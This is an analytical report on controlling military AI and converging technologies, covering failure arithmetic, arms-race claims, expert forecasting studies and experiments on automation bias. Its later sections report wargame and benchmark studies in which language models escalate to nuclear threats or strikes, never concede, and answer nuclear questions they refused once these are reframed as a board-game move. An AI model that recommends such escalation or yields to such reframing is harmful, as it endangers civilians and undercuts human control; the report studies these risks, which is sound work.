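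A timer avoids part of this problem because it needs no signal. According to Breaking Defense, the makers of Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, set it to shut down after a certain time. But a timer limits only how long a mistake lasts, and someone has to choose the limit before knowing what the mission will require.

Failures can also draw in other states. Scharre describes a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure. If one state automates its defences to react faster, the other may feel forced to do the same, until events move too fast for the people in charge to control. He compares this with financial markets, where high-speed trading has contributed to sudden price collapses. Regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading, but no regulator can make two hostile armies pause.

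Danzig's historical example is 1914, when railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation put pressure on governments to strike first. When the German emperor asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him the plans could not be changed. The comparison is suggestive, but it also shows that a system of timetables and officials can become as hard to control as any software. In a more modern case, an AI model might wrongly identify Russia as the source of a North Korean attack on the American electricity grid. The president could still decide whether to retaliate, but on the basis of false information about who attacked.

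Soldiers have less freedom than civilian workers to refuse a new device. An office worker who distrusts one can complain or, as a last resort, resign, but a soldier generally has to obey lawful orders, and an order to wear a badly designed headset may be lawful. This matters most for human enhancement, because a drug or implant acts on the person who receives the order. Commanders also lose a warning of faults, because they cannot see how many users would have refused the device. Armed forces can compensate by letting soldiers of any rank report problems or stop an exercise, just as crew of any rank can stop a landing on an aircraft carrier.

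### Whether there is an arms race

An arms race would worsen both the pressure to field systems early and the danger of escalation. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) described militaries as "racing" to build more autonomous weapons. Scharre, who works at the same think tank, rejected the arms race label three years later. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more states to increase their military spending abnormally fast because they are competing with each other. Normal growth is about 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race exceeds 10%.

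Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 financial year, about 0.7% of its budget. He admitted that such spending is hard to count because AI is a general technology, more like electricity than a missile. Even so, the estimated amount was far too small to push the whole budget past Wallace's threshold.

The Pentagon now wants to increase the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million in the 2026 financial year to $55 billion in 2027, according to The Cipher Brief. The new figure is about 244 times the old one and 11 times the 2020 estimate for AI research. This does not prove that an arms race has begun. The $55 billion is a request, it covers drones and other hardware as well as AI, and it does not show what China is spending. Wallace's test also concerns a state's total military budget, not a single programme.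 But Scharre's remark that AI spending was nowhere near large enough for an arms race no longer describes American plans.

Other critics object to the political use of the idea. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, calls the arms race narrative unsubstantiated and says it serves to justify rushing military AI into use. Officials do argue in these terms. In September 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

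The definition of a race matters less for control than it may appear. Scharre himself warns that states can cut corners on testing if they believe they are in a race, and two governments can both believe this while their budgets grow slowly. He thinks states can resist this pressure, and recommends that they be more open about how they test their systems and avoid talk of a race.

### Rate of harm and time to stop

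A simple calculation shows how some of these differences combine:

harm = harmful actions per hour × (hours to detect + hours to stop)

Suppose a faulty civilian service takes two harmful actions an hour. Its operator notices after one hour and needs another half hour to shut it down, so the fault causes 2 × 1.5 = 3 harmful actions. Now suppose a military system has the same fault but is dispersed over a wide area and often out of contact. Its commanders need four hours to notice and another eight to stop every unit, so the fault causes 2 × 12 = 24 harmful actions.

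Suppose the army has tight release authority, so only certain officers may approve the use of a weapon. They reject most of the faulty proposals, and the rate falls to 0.1 an hour. The military total is then 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, less than half the civilian total, even though the fault lasts eight times as long. The two systems do equal harm when the military rate is 0.25 an hour.

These numbers are invented, only to illustrate what the comparison depends on. An army that is slow to stop a system can compensate by requiring permission for more of the system's actions, but only if the officers catch the errors. If they approve whatever the system proposes, the rate goes back to two an hour and the total to 24.

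The formula also counts all harmful actions equally. Rickli and Vllasi (2025), in *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk*, say that the severity of a risk depends on how many people it affects, how badly, and how probable it is. If each military action did five times as much damage as a civilian one, the 1.2 actions would count as 6, twice the civilian figure. But if the actions were equally serious and the fault occurred only one eighth as often in the army, even the version with 24 actions would do no more harm over the years than the civilian service.

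The formula works least well for escalation. A wrongly fired missile may count as one action that took a minute to detect, but if the other side fires back, switching off the original system no longer ends the harm.

### Reasons to expect better control in the military

Commanders have strong reasons to want weapons they can control. A weapon that picks its own targets may hit their own troops, and one that behaves unpredictably is hard to include in a plan. Scharre accepts that armed forces want systems they can trust, and notes that equipment built to military specifications often withstands harsher conditions than commercial products. Under a US military safety standard, engineers should eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the rest. The US submarine service has an extremely low accident rate, which Scharre attributes to rigorous procedures.

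Armies also have institutions that many companies lack. A chain of command specifies who may authorise an action and who must answer for it. Engineers can provoke a failure repeatedly on a test range without endangering the public, whereas developers of self-driving cars have done some of their testing on public roads. Nuclear weapons have physical safeguards that few civilian products could match.

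None of this guarantees control. A chain of command works on software only if orders can reach it and it can carry them out. Armed forces also tolerate accidents that would ruin many companies. Between 2006 and 2020, by Scharre's count, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 US service members, and accidents overall caused nearly 32% of deaths in the forces. These figures cover accidents of every kind, so they show how much risk the forces accept but don't measure how often they lose control of a technology.

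Civilian failures can be as deadly as military ones. Air France flight 447 crashed after a minor sensor fault switched off the autopilot and a pilot who unexpectedly had to fly manually stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands. A power cut like England's in August 2019 could kill many people who depend on heating or medical equipment if it happened in winter and lasted longer. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, expect the damage from malfunctions to grow as machine learning spreads, although the accidents they describe are hypothetical.

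The same formula can also give a lower figure for a military system than for a civilian one. If dosing software used by a large group of hospitals gave 100 patients an hour the wrong amount of a drug, and the hospitals stopped it after an hour and a half, 150 patients would be affected. That is more than six times the 24 harmful actions of the dispersed military system. A military hospital might well use the same software, and belonging to an army would not put its patients in greater danger.

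## What experts foresee when technologies are combined

The numbers in these calculations are invented. Until someone measures real ones, governments can ask specialists what they expect when technologies are combined. The UK government published two such studies in August 2025, one based on interviews and the other a review of research papers, both mainly about cyber security.

### Naming new combinations

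For *Securing converged technologies*, Dwyer and Brough (2025) asked 20 specialists which combinations of technologies would matter most for cyber security and which were most likely to appear within 10 to 15 years. In January and February 2025, they interviewed 16 of the specialists online for about an hour each and held a three-hour workshop with the other four, partly to check their first results.

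The participants named 20 kinds of technology with some confidence but struggled to combine them. Together they suggested nine pairs, most often AI with quantum technologies. Others included AI with weaponry, AI with biotechnology, and biotechnology with military processes, such as implants or health tracking for soldiers.

No participant named a combination of three or more technologies. One described a phone that joined a quantum random number generator, AI security software and a smart ring, but as an example of parts that would stay isolated from one another. Every interview was about cyber security, so a pair such as AI and biotechnology arguably involved a third technology.

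Every technology the participants named was already on a list published by NATO or the European Union, and many participants cited such documents. Their answers may therefore partly reflect what cyber security specialists read. Dwyer and Brough suspect that the participants' mental models were limited, and that people need a more structured exercise to answer such abstract questions. Six participants used the smartphone to explain convergence. It combines far more than three technologies, so these participants could recognise a large combination once it existed.

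The experts found it hard to predict combinations, but this does not show that the ones they missed are dangerous or that nobody could find out how they behave. For example, failing to foresee earphones with a heart-rate sensor does not mean that the earphones are harmful or that testing them would be useless. The interviewers also did not ask how known parts would behave together, which is what a developer who connects an AI model to a soldier's heart monitor has to predict.

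The study also gives little reason to think that the participants could predict single technologies well. Two mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised the industry with a new language model while the study was under way. Another said nobody could have foreseen what ChatGPT would mean for security. If specialists are often wrong about single technologies too, their mistakes about combinations are weak evidence that combining technologies makes prediction harder.

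The sample was small and narrow. Dwyer and Brough found all but one of the participants among their own contacts, and most had worked mainly in the UK. The participants' fields were cyber policy, computer science, cyber defence, international relations and futures research, so none was mainly a specialist in medicine or the brain. Dwyer and Brough warn against generalising from the results.

One participant thought security problems arise when companies merge products too quickly to make money, rather than from convergence itself. The participant expected Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to cause unforeseen problems because everyone had rushed and tested too little. The participants advised governments to concentrate on technologies close to deployment, because many effects on security only become visible then. This advice is sensible, but a product close to deployment is already expensive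 to change, which is the problem described by Collingridge's dilemma.

Some participants thought the effects of convergence might be easier to assess in defence, because specialists can model the development of military technology more rigorously. Others thought everyday harms might be easier to assess. Participants found technologies with few users simpler to follow, which would include specialised military equipment. But their example of such a technology, software for breaking into computers, is now spreading to more users.

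An enemy who looks for failures makes a military system harder to assess, but one participant pointed out that attackers have no incentive to innovate more than necessary. An army may therefore be able to predict many attacks by asking which known method would take the least effort. Even the participants who thought defence easier did not consider it straightforward, because all agreed that weaknesses can appear in unexpected ways.

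### What research on pairs has found

People who can't think of combinations unaided may still find them in published research. Ash, Thomas and Anthi (2025), in *Emerging technologies and their effect on cyber security*, started with the 46 technologies from the earlier counting argument. They could not assess all 1,035 possible pairs by hand, so they wrote a program that searched Google Scholar for each pair together with the word "cyber" and counted the results from 2021 to 2024.

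The researchers then selected 11 of the 1,035 pairs, about 1%, partly because they scored well in this search and partly to cover a range of subjects. The total is slightly inflated because the list has separate entries for "automated vehicles" and "autonomous vehicles", and for "swarm" and "swarm intelligence". A more serious weakness is that the search counts measure how much people write about a pair, which depends on funding and fashion as well as danger. The researchers acknowledge that this may give AI too much weight.

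A first search for papers on **brain-computer interfaces with robotics** found 268, of which seven met the criteria for inclusion. In such a system, sensors measure electrical signals from the brain, or sometimes from muscles. A machine-learning model interprets the signals as an intended movement, and a robot arm, wheelchair or drone carries it out. Control accuracy can reach 70% to 90%, so roughly 10 to 30 of every 100 commands would go wrong even without an attacker.

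An attacker can also make the model misread a signal by adding a small disturbance to it. Some disturbances work against several models, although researchers have built a detector that catches more than 90% of them. Attackers could also use the wireless connection through which doctors adjust a device, or show the wearer images chosen to provoke brain activity that reveals private information. The review mentions friendly fire as a possible result in military use but describes no case of it.

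Some of the experimental evidence comes from muscle signals, a less direct link to the brain. In a 2021 experiment, researchers misled a model that turned muscle signals into robot commands. Ash and colleagues write that a 2022 paper extended the attack to brain signals, but the cited paper's title refers to muscle signals.

These findings support part of the claim that combinations are harder to predict. The combination made an error more harmful, since a misread brain signal does little damage when it moves a cursor but may injure someone when it controls a drone. However, the weakness was already known from image recognition, where a small change to a picture can make a model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. An engineer who knew this could have expected similar trouble with brain signals.

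Ash and colleagues found something similar when they studied small connected devices combined with "edge computing", which processes data close to where the devices collect it. Familiar problems such as data theft and malicious software became more serious because the devices were numerous, varied and often too weak to run strong protection. The researchers found no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability.

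The review also named several groups of three technologies, including brain-computer interfaces, robotics and AI. This suggests that the interviewees named none partly because thinking of such a group during an interview is harder than recognising one in a stack of papers.

Ash and colleagues found no suitable paper on combining **swarms with neurotechnology**, even after they dropped words such as "convergence" from the search. A swarm is a group of robots or drones that coordinate with one another, and neurotechnology covers devices that read or influence the nervous system. The researchers had picked the pair after their automated count, but the results turned out to be false positives. They concluded that there are currently no significant cyber security considerations between the two fields.

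That conclusion is too strong, because a lack of papers may only mean that nobody has studied the question. It also depends on how topics are labelled. The same review discusses, under brain-computer interfaces and robotics, using brain signals to control drones and a system that links several brains to several robots. Neither counted towards the pair, but both would be highly relevant to an army that planned to let one soldier command a swarm by thought.

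### Scoring the expected harm

The two UK studies did not estimate how likely or how damaging each combination would be. In an earlier survey for *Negative Multiplicity*, Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg asked 30 experts to score the expected effects of 12 military technologies up to 2040. They carried out the survey in autumn 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

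They asked about three effects:

- Arms race stability means that states have no incentive to build more or better nuclear weapons.
- Crisis stability means that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.
- Humanitarian principles cover the moral and legal limits on force, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

The first two measures concerned only the United States' relations with Russia and with China. The experts could score each technology from zero to five on how much it might strengthen an outcome, and separately on how much it might weaken it, so they could record that the same technology might do both.

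The survey's roughly 8,000 numerical answers came from only 30 experts. Each technology had 48 questions that asked for a choice or a score, so the experts would have given 17,280 answers if they had all answered everything. The researchers encouraged them to score only technologies they felt confident about, and each question received about 14 answers on average.

The experts expected AI for cyber operations to weaken crisis stability, arms race stability and humanitarian principles. They expected both physical and cognitive human enhancement to strengthen crisis stability but weaken the other two. These forecasts don't measure whether anyone can control the technology. For example, an implant might make a nuclear crisis slightly less dangerous and still behave unpredictably in the soldier who carries it.

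The categories were also very broad. The experts gave one set of scores for all physical enhancement, which included powered suits, painkilling drugs, light body armour and genetic manipulation. Cognitive enhancement was already partly a combination, because it included brain-computer interfaces and close cooperation with AI. But the experts did not score these two separately, so nobody can tell from the results whether combining them made the expected effects better or worse.

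Purpose mattered as much as the underlying technology. The experts expected AI to strengthen both kinds of stability when it was used for command, communications and surveillance, because governments would see more clearly what was happening. The same model could therefore help if an army used it to understand an opponent's movements, but do harm if the army used it to break into the opponent's computers.

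Favaro and colleagues then used a machine-learning program to group the technologies by effect. The grouping works as if each technology had a position in a room. Its distance along one wall represents its effect on arms races, its distance along the adjacent wall its effect on crises, and its height its effect on humanitarian principles. The program groups technologies that are close together, whatever they are made of. It found five clusters, and the technologies in the most harmful one had little or nothing in common technically.

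The clusters are a useful warning to governments that assign each technology to a separate office, because two offices may be working on the same danger without knowing it. But the clusters don't show what happens when the technologies in them are connected. Alcohol and lack of sleep, for example, would belong in the same cluster because both slow a driver's reactions. To learn whether the combination is worse than the two effects added together, researchers would have to test tired drivers with and without alcohol.

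### A formula for converging risks

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) drew on many more people. The Federation, a think tank founded by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs, held a series of workshops with the Future of Life Institute, which also funded the work. More than 300 people attended and discussed AI in connection with biological threats, cyber security, nuclear risk and military use. Human enhancement was not one of the four themes. The report states that its views are not necessarily those of the participants, so the attendance figure shows how wide the consultation was but not how many participants agreed with the conclusions.

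The authors argue that the risk emerges from interactions between capable AI and the institutions and infrastructure around it. To analyse it they use a formula familiar in national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the actors, intentions and capabilities that could lead to harm. Vulnerability means the weaknesses in technology, institutions or teams of people and machines that let a threat succeed. Consequence is the resulting harm. For a soldier's headset, the threat might be a foreign intelligence service that wants to falsify the display, the vulnerability a badly protected network, and the consequence a strike on the wrong building.

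Because the formula multiplies its factors, moderate changes in each can produce a large change in risk. If AI raised each factor by 20%, the risk would grow by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). But if AI halved the vulnerability by helping defenders repair their software, and still raised the other two factors by 20%, the risk would fall by 28% (1.2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.72). These percentages are made up, and the formula alone is not enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

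The formula also fits attacks better than accidents. An analyst who looked only for hostile actors would set the threat from a faulty sensor at zero, and the formula would then give zero risk for the kind of accident that worried Danzig. The Federation's definition avoids this if a capability counts as a threat even when nobody intends harm. The factors may also not be independent. The report acknowledges that if people lost control of a very powerful AI system, a weakness in their oversight would turn the system itself into a threat. In that case, where control matters most, an analyst could no longer estimate threat and vulnerability separately.

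Much also depends on what people think AI will become. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three views:

- AI is largely a "mirage", and the main dangers are hype, fraud and systems put into use too early.
- AI is a "normal technology", powerful but manageable, that spreads unevenly through fallible institutions.
- AI could become an "autonomous power" that people may be unable to control.

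The report mostly uses the second and third views because it considers the global risks most visible there. This is reasonable for a study of severe risks, but it means the result is not evidence against the first view. The report also asks policymakers to say what evidence would support or challenge a supposed risk, and whether that evidence would arrive in time to change course. Few forecasts about converging technologies meet that standard.

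### How earlier forecasts turned out

McCreight (2013), in *Convergent Technologies and Future Strategic Security Threats*, urged the United States to treat convergence as a top strategic priority. He called it a fair estimate that by 2023 "major elements of CT [convergent technologies] integration and deliberate blending will have already occurred", and he expected considerable experimentation by then. He did not define "major elements" or say how to measure integration, so it is hard to judge whether the forecast came true.

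The grade therefore depends on how strictly one reads him:

| Reading of the forecast | What had happened by 2023 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers would experiment with combinations | They had connected body signals, AI models and robots, and had tested attacks on such systems | Correct |
| Some combinations would be in ordinary use | Companies were selling security software that used machine learning to detect attacks | Correct, but an easy test |
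| Armed forces would have fielded systems that joined AI, enhancement and networks | The US Army had tried to turn HoloLens into a soldier's headset, but the successor programme was still at the prototype stage in 2026 | Not met on public evidence |

Evidence from secret programmes could change the last grade, but a forecast that only such evidence could confirm is of little use to the public. McCreight was more specific elsewhere in the article. He expected cyber systems to join with AI within about ten years, which they did, and robotics to merge with research on nanoscale biology, which had made much less progress. Ash and colleagues' first search for work on the security of tiny connected devices inside the body found only one usable paper, and its authors had found few others.

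McCreight gave no date for his most dramatic examples. He imagined superhuman fighters against whom conventional weapons would be useless, and airborne machines small enough to enter people's brains and direct their thoughts. Neither had publicly appeared by 2023. He defended such scenarios by noting that few researchers called them impossible, and he compared doubting them to ignoring every unlikely but catastrophic threat. But threats that are "not impossible" can have very different probabilities, and a government with a limited budget has to choose among them.

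Predictions made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020 did better. Favaro and colleagues cite a review by Kott and Perconti, which found that these predictions were relatively accurate overall, though less so for technologies that gather or process information than for those with mainly physical effects. Armstrong and Sotala found separately that experts had a poor record of forecasting progress in AI. If this pattern holds, forecasts about a powered suit should be more reliable than forecasts about the AI that might control it.

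Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst, predicted in 2000 that only two of 29 areas of technology, computer hardware and computer software, would bring revolutionary change by 2020. In 2018 he judged most of his estimates correct. Although this was his own assessment, it suggests that a forecaster can do reasonably well by expecting most technologies to change slowly. None of these three studies tested predictions about how particular technologies would behave when connected.

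### Threats that drift away from the technology

Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2018), in *Anticipating emerging biotechnology threats*, argue that officials and scientists often predict what an enemy will do with a technology directly from what the technology might do. They leave out the skills, money, organisation and time needed to make it work.

Hopes for a technology can be exaggerated, as fears can. In 1955 Harold Stassen, an adviser to President Eisenhower, wrote that nuclear energy could create a world without disease or hunger. In 1986 Douglas Feith, a US defence official, warned that biotechnology would let any country willing to break the rules make new and better biological weapons. Similar warnings continued for three decades. Yet Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found little evidence that any particular state or terrorist group had used the new techniques to make such weapons.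 The Soviet Union tried to use genetic engineering, but technical, organisational and economic obstacles kept it from producing viable weapons.

The main example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes that became widely available after 2012. Some scientists suggested that an amateur could use it in a garage to spread altered genes through a population of animals or plants. In practice, CRISPR sometimes changed the wrong part of the DNA, and researchers struggled to repeat one another's results. Software meant to predict the unwanted changes missed a fair number of them.

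An unpredictable tool is less attractive to someone who wants a reliable weapon, so the threat from deliberate use may be smaller than it looks. But accidents are more likely when people use such a tool anyway. McCreight's superhuman fighters would need drugs, implants and AI that all worked dependably together. An army is more likely to face a modest device that works most of the time and fails in ways its makers did not expect.

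Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote about gene editing and past weapons programmes, so their criticism may not apply to software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Some attempts may also have been kept secret. Obstacles that stopped earlier programmes may shrink. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI which helps researchers analyse biological data could also make harmful experiments easier. Still, the history is a reason to ask who could build a combination, and what they would need, before assuming that it will appear.

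Even an apparent surprise in the laboratory needs checking. In 2017 researchers reported that CRISPR had corrected a gene for blindness in mice but had apparently also caused nearly 1,400 small mutations and more than 100 larger changes that no software had predicted. Shares in the two largest companies developing CRISPR treatments fell by almost 15% in a day. Critics then pointed out that the researchers had compared only two treated mice with one untreated mouse, and that the differences might have been inherited. The journal retracted the paper in 2018 because, without better controls, nobody could tell whether CRISPR had caused the mutations.

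## Experiments on people who decide with AI

Researchers have run controlled experiments on the simplest military combination, a person who receives advice from an AI system. Governments often promise to keep a human in the loop, but the human keeps the deployer in control only if they can tell good advice from bad.

Suppose a volunteer has ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture is friendly or hostile. She correctly concludes from the shape of its wings and tail that it is hostile, but changes her answer when an AI system identifies it as friendly. This is automation bias. If she had instead rejected correct advice from the system, psychologists would call it algorithm aversion.

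In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave this task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet classified ten aircraft. After most answers, the cadet received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could then change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in a 2022 survey in nine countries.

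The researchers analysed the five easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information for a correct answer. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right and this mistake was therefore impossible. In trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets would switch to it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%).

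Training may not explain the difference. During practice rounds without time pressure, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians only 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education helped but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI, but in the same analysis greater knowledge of AI did not predict fewer errors.

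Horowitz and Kahn had found a link between automation bias and knowledge of AI in the full 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The bias was worst among people with a little experience of AI and weaker among those with the most. This pattern resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. But only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets, so the survey provides little evidence about specialists.

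The cadets were influenced more by how the researchers described the adviser's testing than by whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. This is sensible if such descriptions are true, but here the descriptions had nothing to do with the adviser's accuracy. An army that exaggerates how thoroughly it has tested a system could therefore make its soldiers worse at catching the system's errors.

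Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so 45% of all trials would be around 90% of those with correct advice. The figure probably includes many trials in which people kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

### Advice on whether to kill

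Volunteers deferred to AI much more often when they could rely only on memory. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers saw eight pictures of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The volunteer then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

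When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory experiment reversed their identification in 58% of cases, and the 423 people in an online version did so in 67%. Their accuracy in those trials fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot disagreed half the time, so accuracy over all trials fell less, to roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online.

This supports a modest version of the claim that combinations are harder to predict than their parts. Testing the robot and the volunteers separately would have shown that the robot was guessing and that the volunteers were fairly accurate, but not how often the volunteers would give in to the robot.

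The robot had told the laboratory volunteers that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Its appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box still changed people's minds in 65% of disagreements. Volunteers changed their minds more often if they were unsure of their answer or considered the robot intelligent.

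"Overtrust" may be a harsh word for this, because nobody told the volunteers whether their earlier answers had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. A person who is 55% sure of an answer has good reason to defer to an adviser who seems to be right 80% of the time. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that their task does not reproduce how armed forces identify targets. The West Point volunteers could compare each aircraft with a guide, which probably helps explain why they changed their answers less.

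Holbrook's volunteers had no human adviser, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have deferred to a person just as readily. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 62 US military cadets. The cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant, then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. Their assistant recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which sacrificed all the civilians.

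About 49% of the cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer, as did 48% of those with a human assistant. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. Some might have done so only because the researchers asked again, which the experiment couldn't check because it had no group without advice. The question also had no correct answer, so the experiment shows that the assistants influenced the cadets, but not that they led them into error.

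These results suggest that people defer to advisers in general, not only to machines. But a fault in an AI model can mislead every unit that uses it at the same time, while a human analyst's mistake misleads one team.

Experiments with serving officers are rarer. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to find out what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Such a survey measures stated trust, and an officer who claims to distrust a system may still accept its advice at the end of a night shift.

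### Language models in simulated crises

The advisers in these experiments mostly gave one of two answers, whereas a language model, an AI system that produces text, can propose a whole plan. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models may still shape the assessments and options that leaders receive. Researchers have studied this mainly by letting models make the decisions in simulated crises without human approval.

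*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the design of a simulation in which Rivera and colleagues tested five models in 2024. In each game, eight copies of one model played different countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. Conflict increased at first with every model, even when the game began peacefully, and no model reduced it over a game. The researchers found no predictable pattern in the escalation, which in rare cases ended in nuclear strikes.

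Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated non-nuclear crisis between the United States and China. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models can be more aggressive, and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Neither Payne's own study nor Jensen's had human players, so neither can show whether a model is more warlike than a person in the same position.

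Payne had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation and predicted each other's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

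| Model | Tactical nuclear strike or worse | Threat of strategic nuclear strike or worse | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from few games. Each model played 12 games against the others and both sides of one game against itself, so 7% is one case and 14% is two.

Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars resulted from a rule Payne had added to simulate technical faults or unauthorised acts. The rule occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one, and only the affected player knew that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. These choices were already extreme, but the 14% partly measures the rule's effect. Some of Payne's footnotes nevertheless describe the outcome as the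 model's choice. Gemini's one full nuclear war was deliberate.

Deadlines seemed to matter more than the choice of model. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games that had no deadline but won six of the eight that had one. Its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where full nuclear war is 1,000. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of the six with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios themselves. Still, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have wrongly expected it to show restraint.

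Eight of the available actions were concessions, but none of the models chose one, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that the models' training may discourage giving in. The game's rules may also have discouraged it, because if neither side won outright, the player in the stronger final position won.

The rules can even make a nuclear strike the best move. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two invented countries compete for a resource called "oranium", but only one has nuclear weapons. It wins if it launches them, and the other country cannot retaliate. A launch in this game may therefore only show that the model can apply the rules. Responses also depended on wording. Several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, but all nine played when Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. Some recommended a strike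 far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

Jensen and colleagues tested such effects on a much larger scale. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and created 9,514 versions by changing the country that had to decide and adding sentences. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude made none.

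When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others, so a leader who asked only once would not know that the model might have answered differently. Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The researchers set it to 1 for all the models and did not test lower values. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and recommended nuclear use most often.

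Models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because the countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, increasing the rate by up to eight percentage points, depending on the model.

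Both Payne and Jensen tested GPT-5.2, and the number of turns in Payne's games may explain part of the difference between their results. As a rough calculation, if a model chose nuclear use in 2% of its decisions, the upper limit in Jensen's results, and each decision was independent, the chance of at least one nuclear strike in 16 turns would be 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, and GPT-5.2 made at least one nuclear strike in 64% of them. The opponent, the deadlines and the other rules probably matter as well. An army would therefore have to test a model with the instructions, documents and tools that its staff will actually use, as Jensen and colleagues recommend.

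### Whether a human in the loop restores control

The West Point results allow a rough estimate of how many of an AI's wrong recommendations a person would catch. If the cadets were as accurate in the experiment as in the practice rounds, they would have made the AI's mistake on their own in 23% of the trials with wrong advice, and the advice would have misled them in another 8%. They would have caught the AI's error in the remaining 69% or so. By the same calculation, the civilians would have caught 34%. Both estimates are probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit. Even so, the benefit of having the cadets in the loop is not small, whereas Danzig argued that humans in the loop bring little benefit, and less over time.

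Suppose an AI model proposes 100 strikes, ten of them wrong, and an officer has to approve each one. If the officer rejects 70% of the wrong proposals and 5% of the right ones, wrong strikes fall from ten to three, but the officer also blocks 4.5 justified strikes. With a better model that makes only two errors, the same officer prevents 1.4 wrong strikes and blocks 4.9 justified ones. The benefit of this review declines as the model improves, as Danzig expected, but an army may still accept losing some justified strikes if a wrong one would kill civilians.

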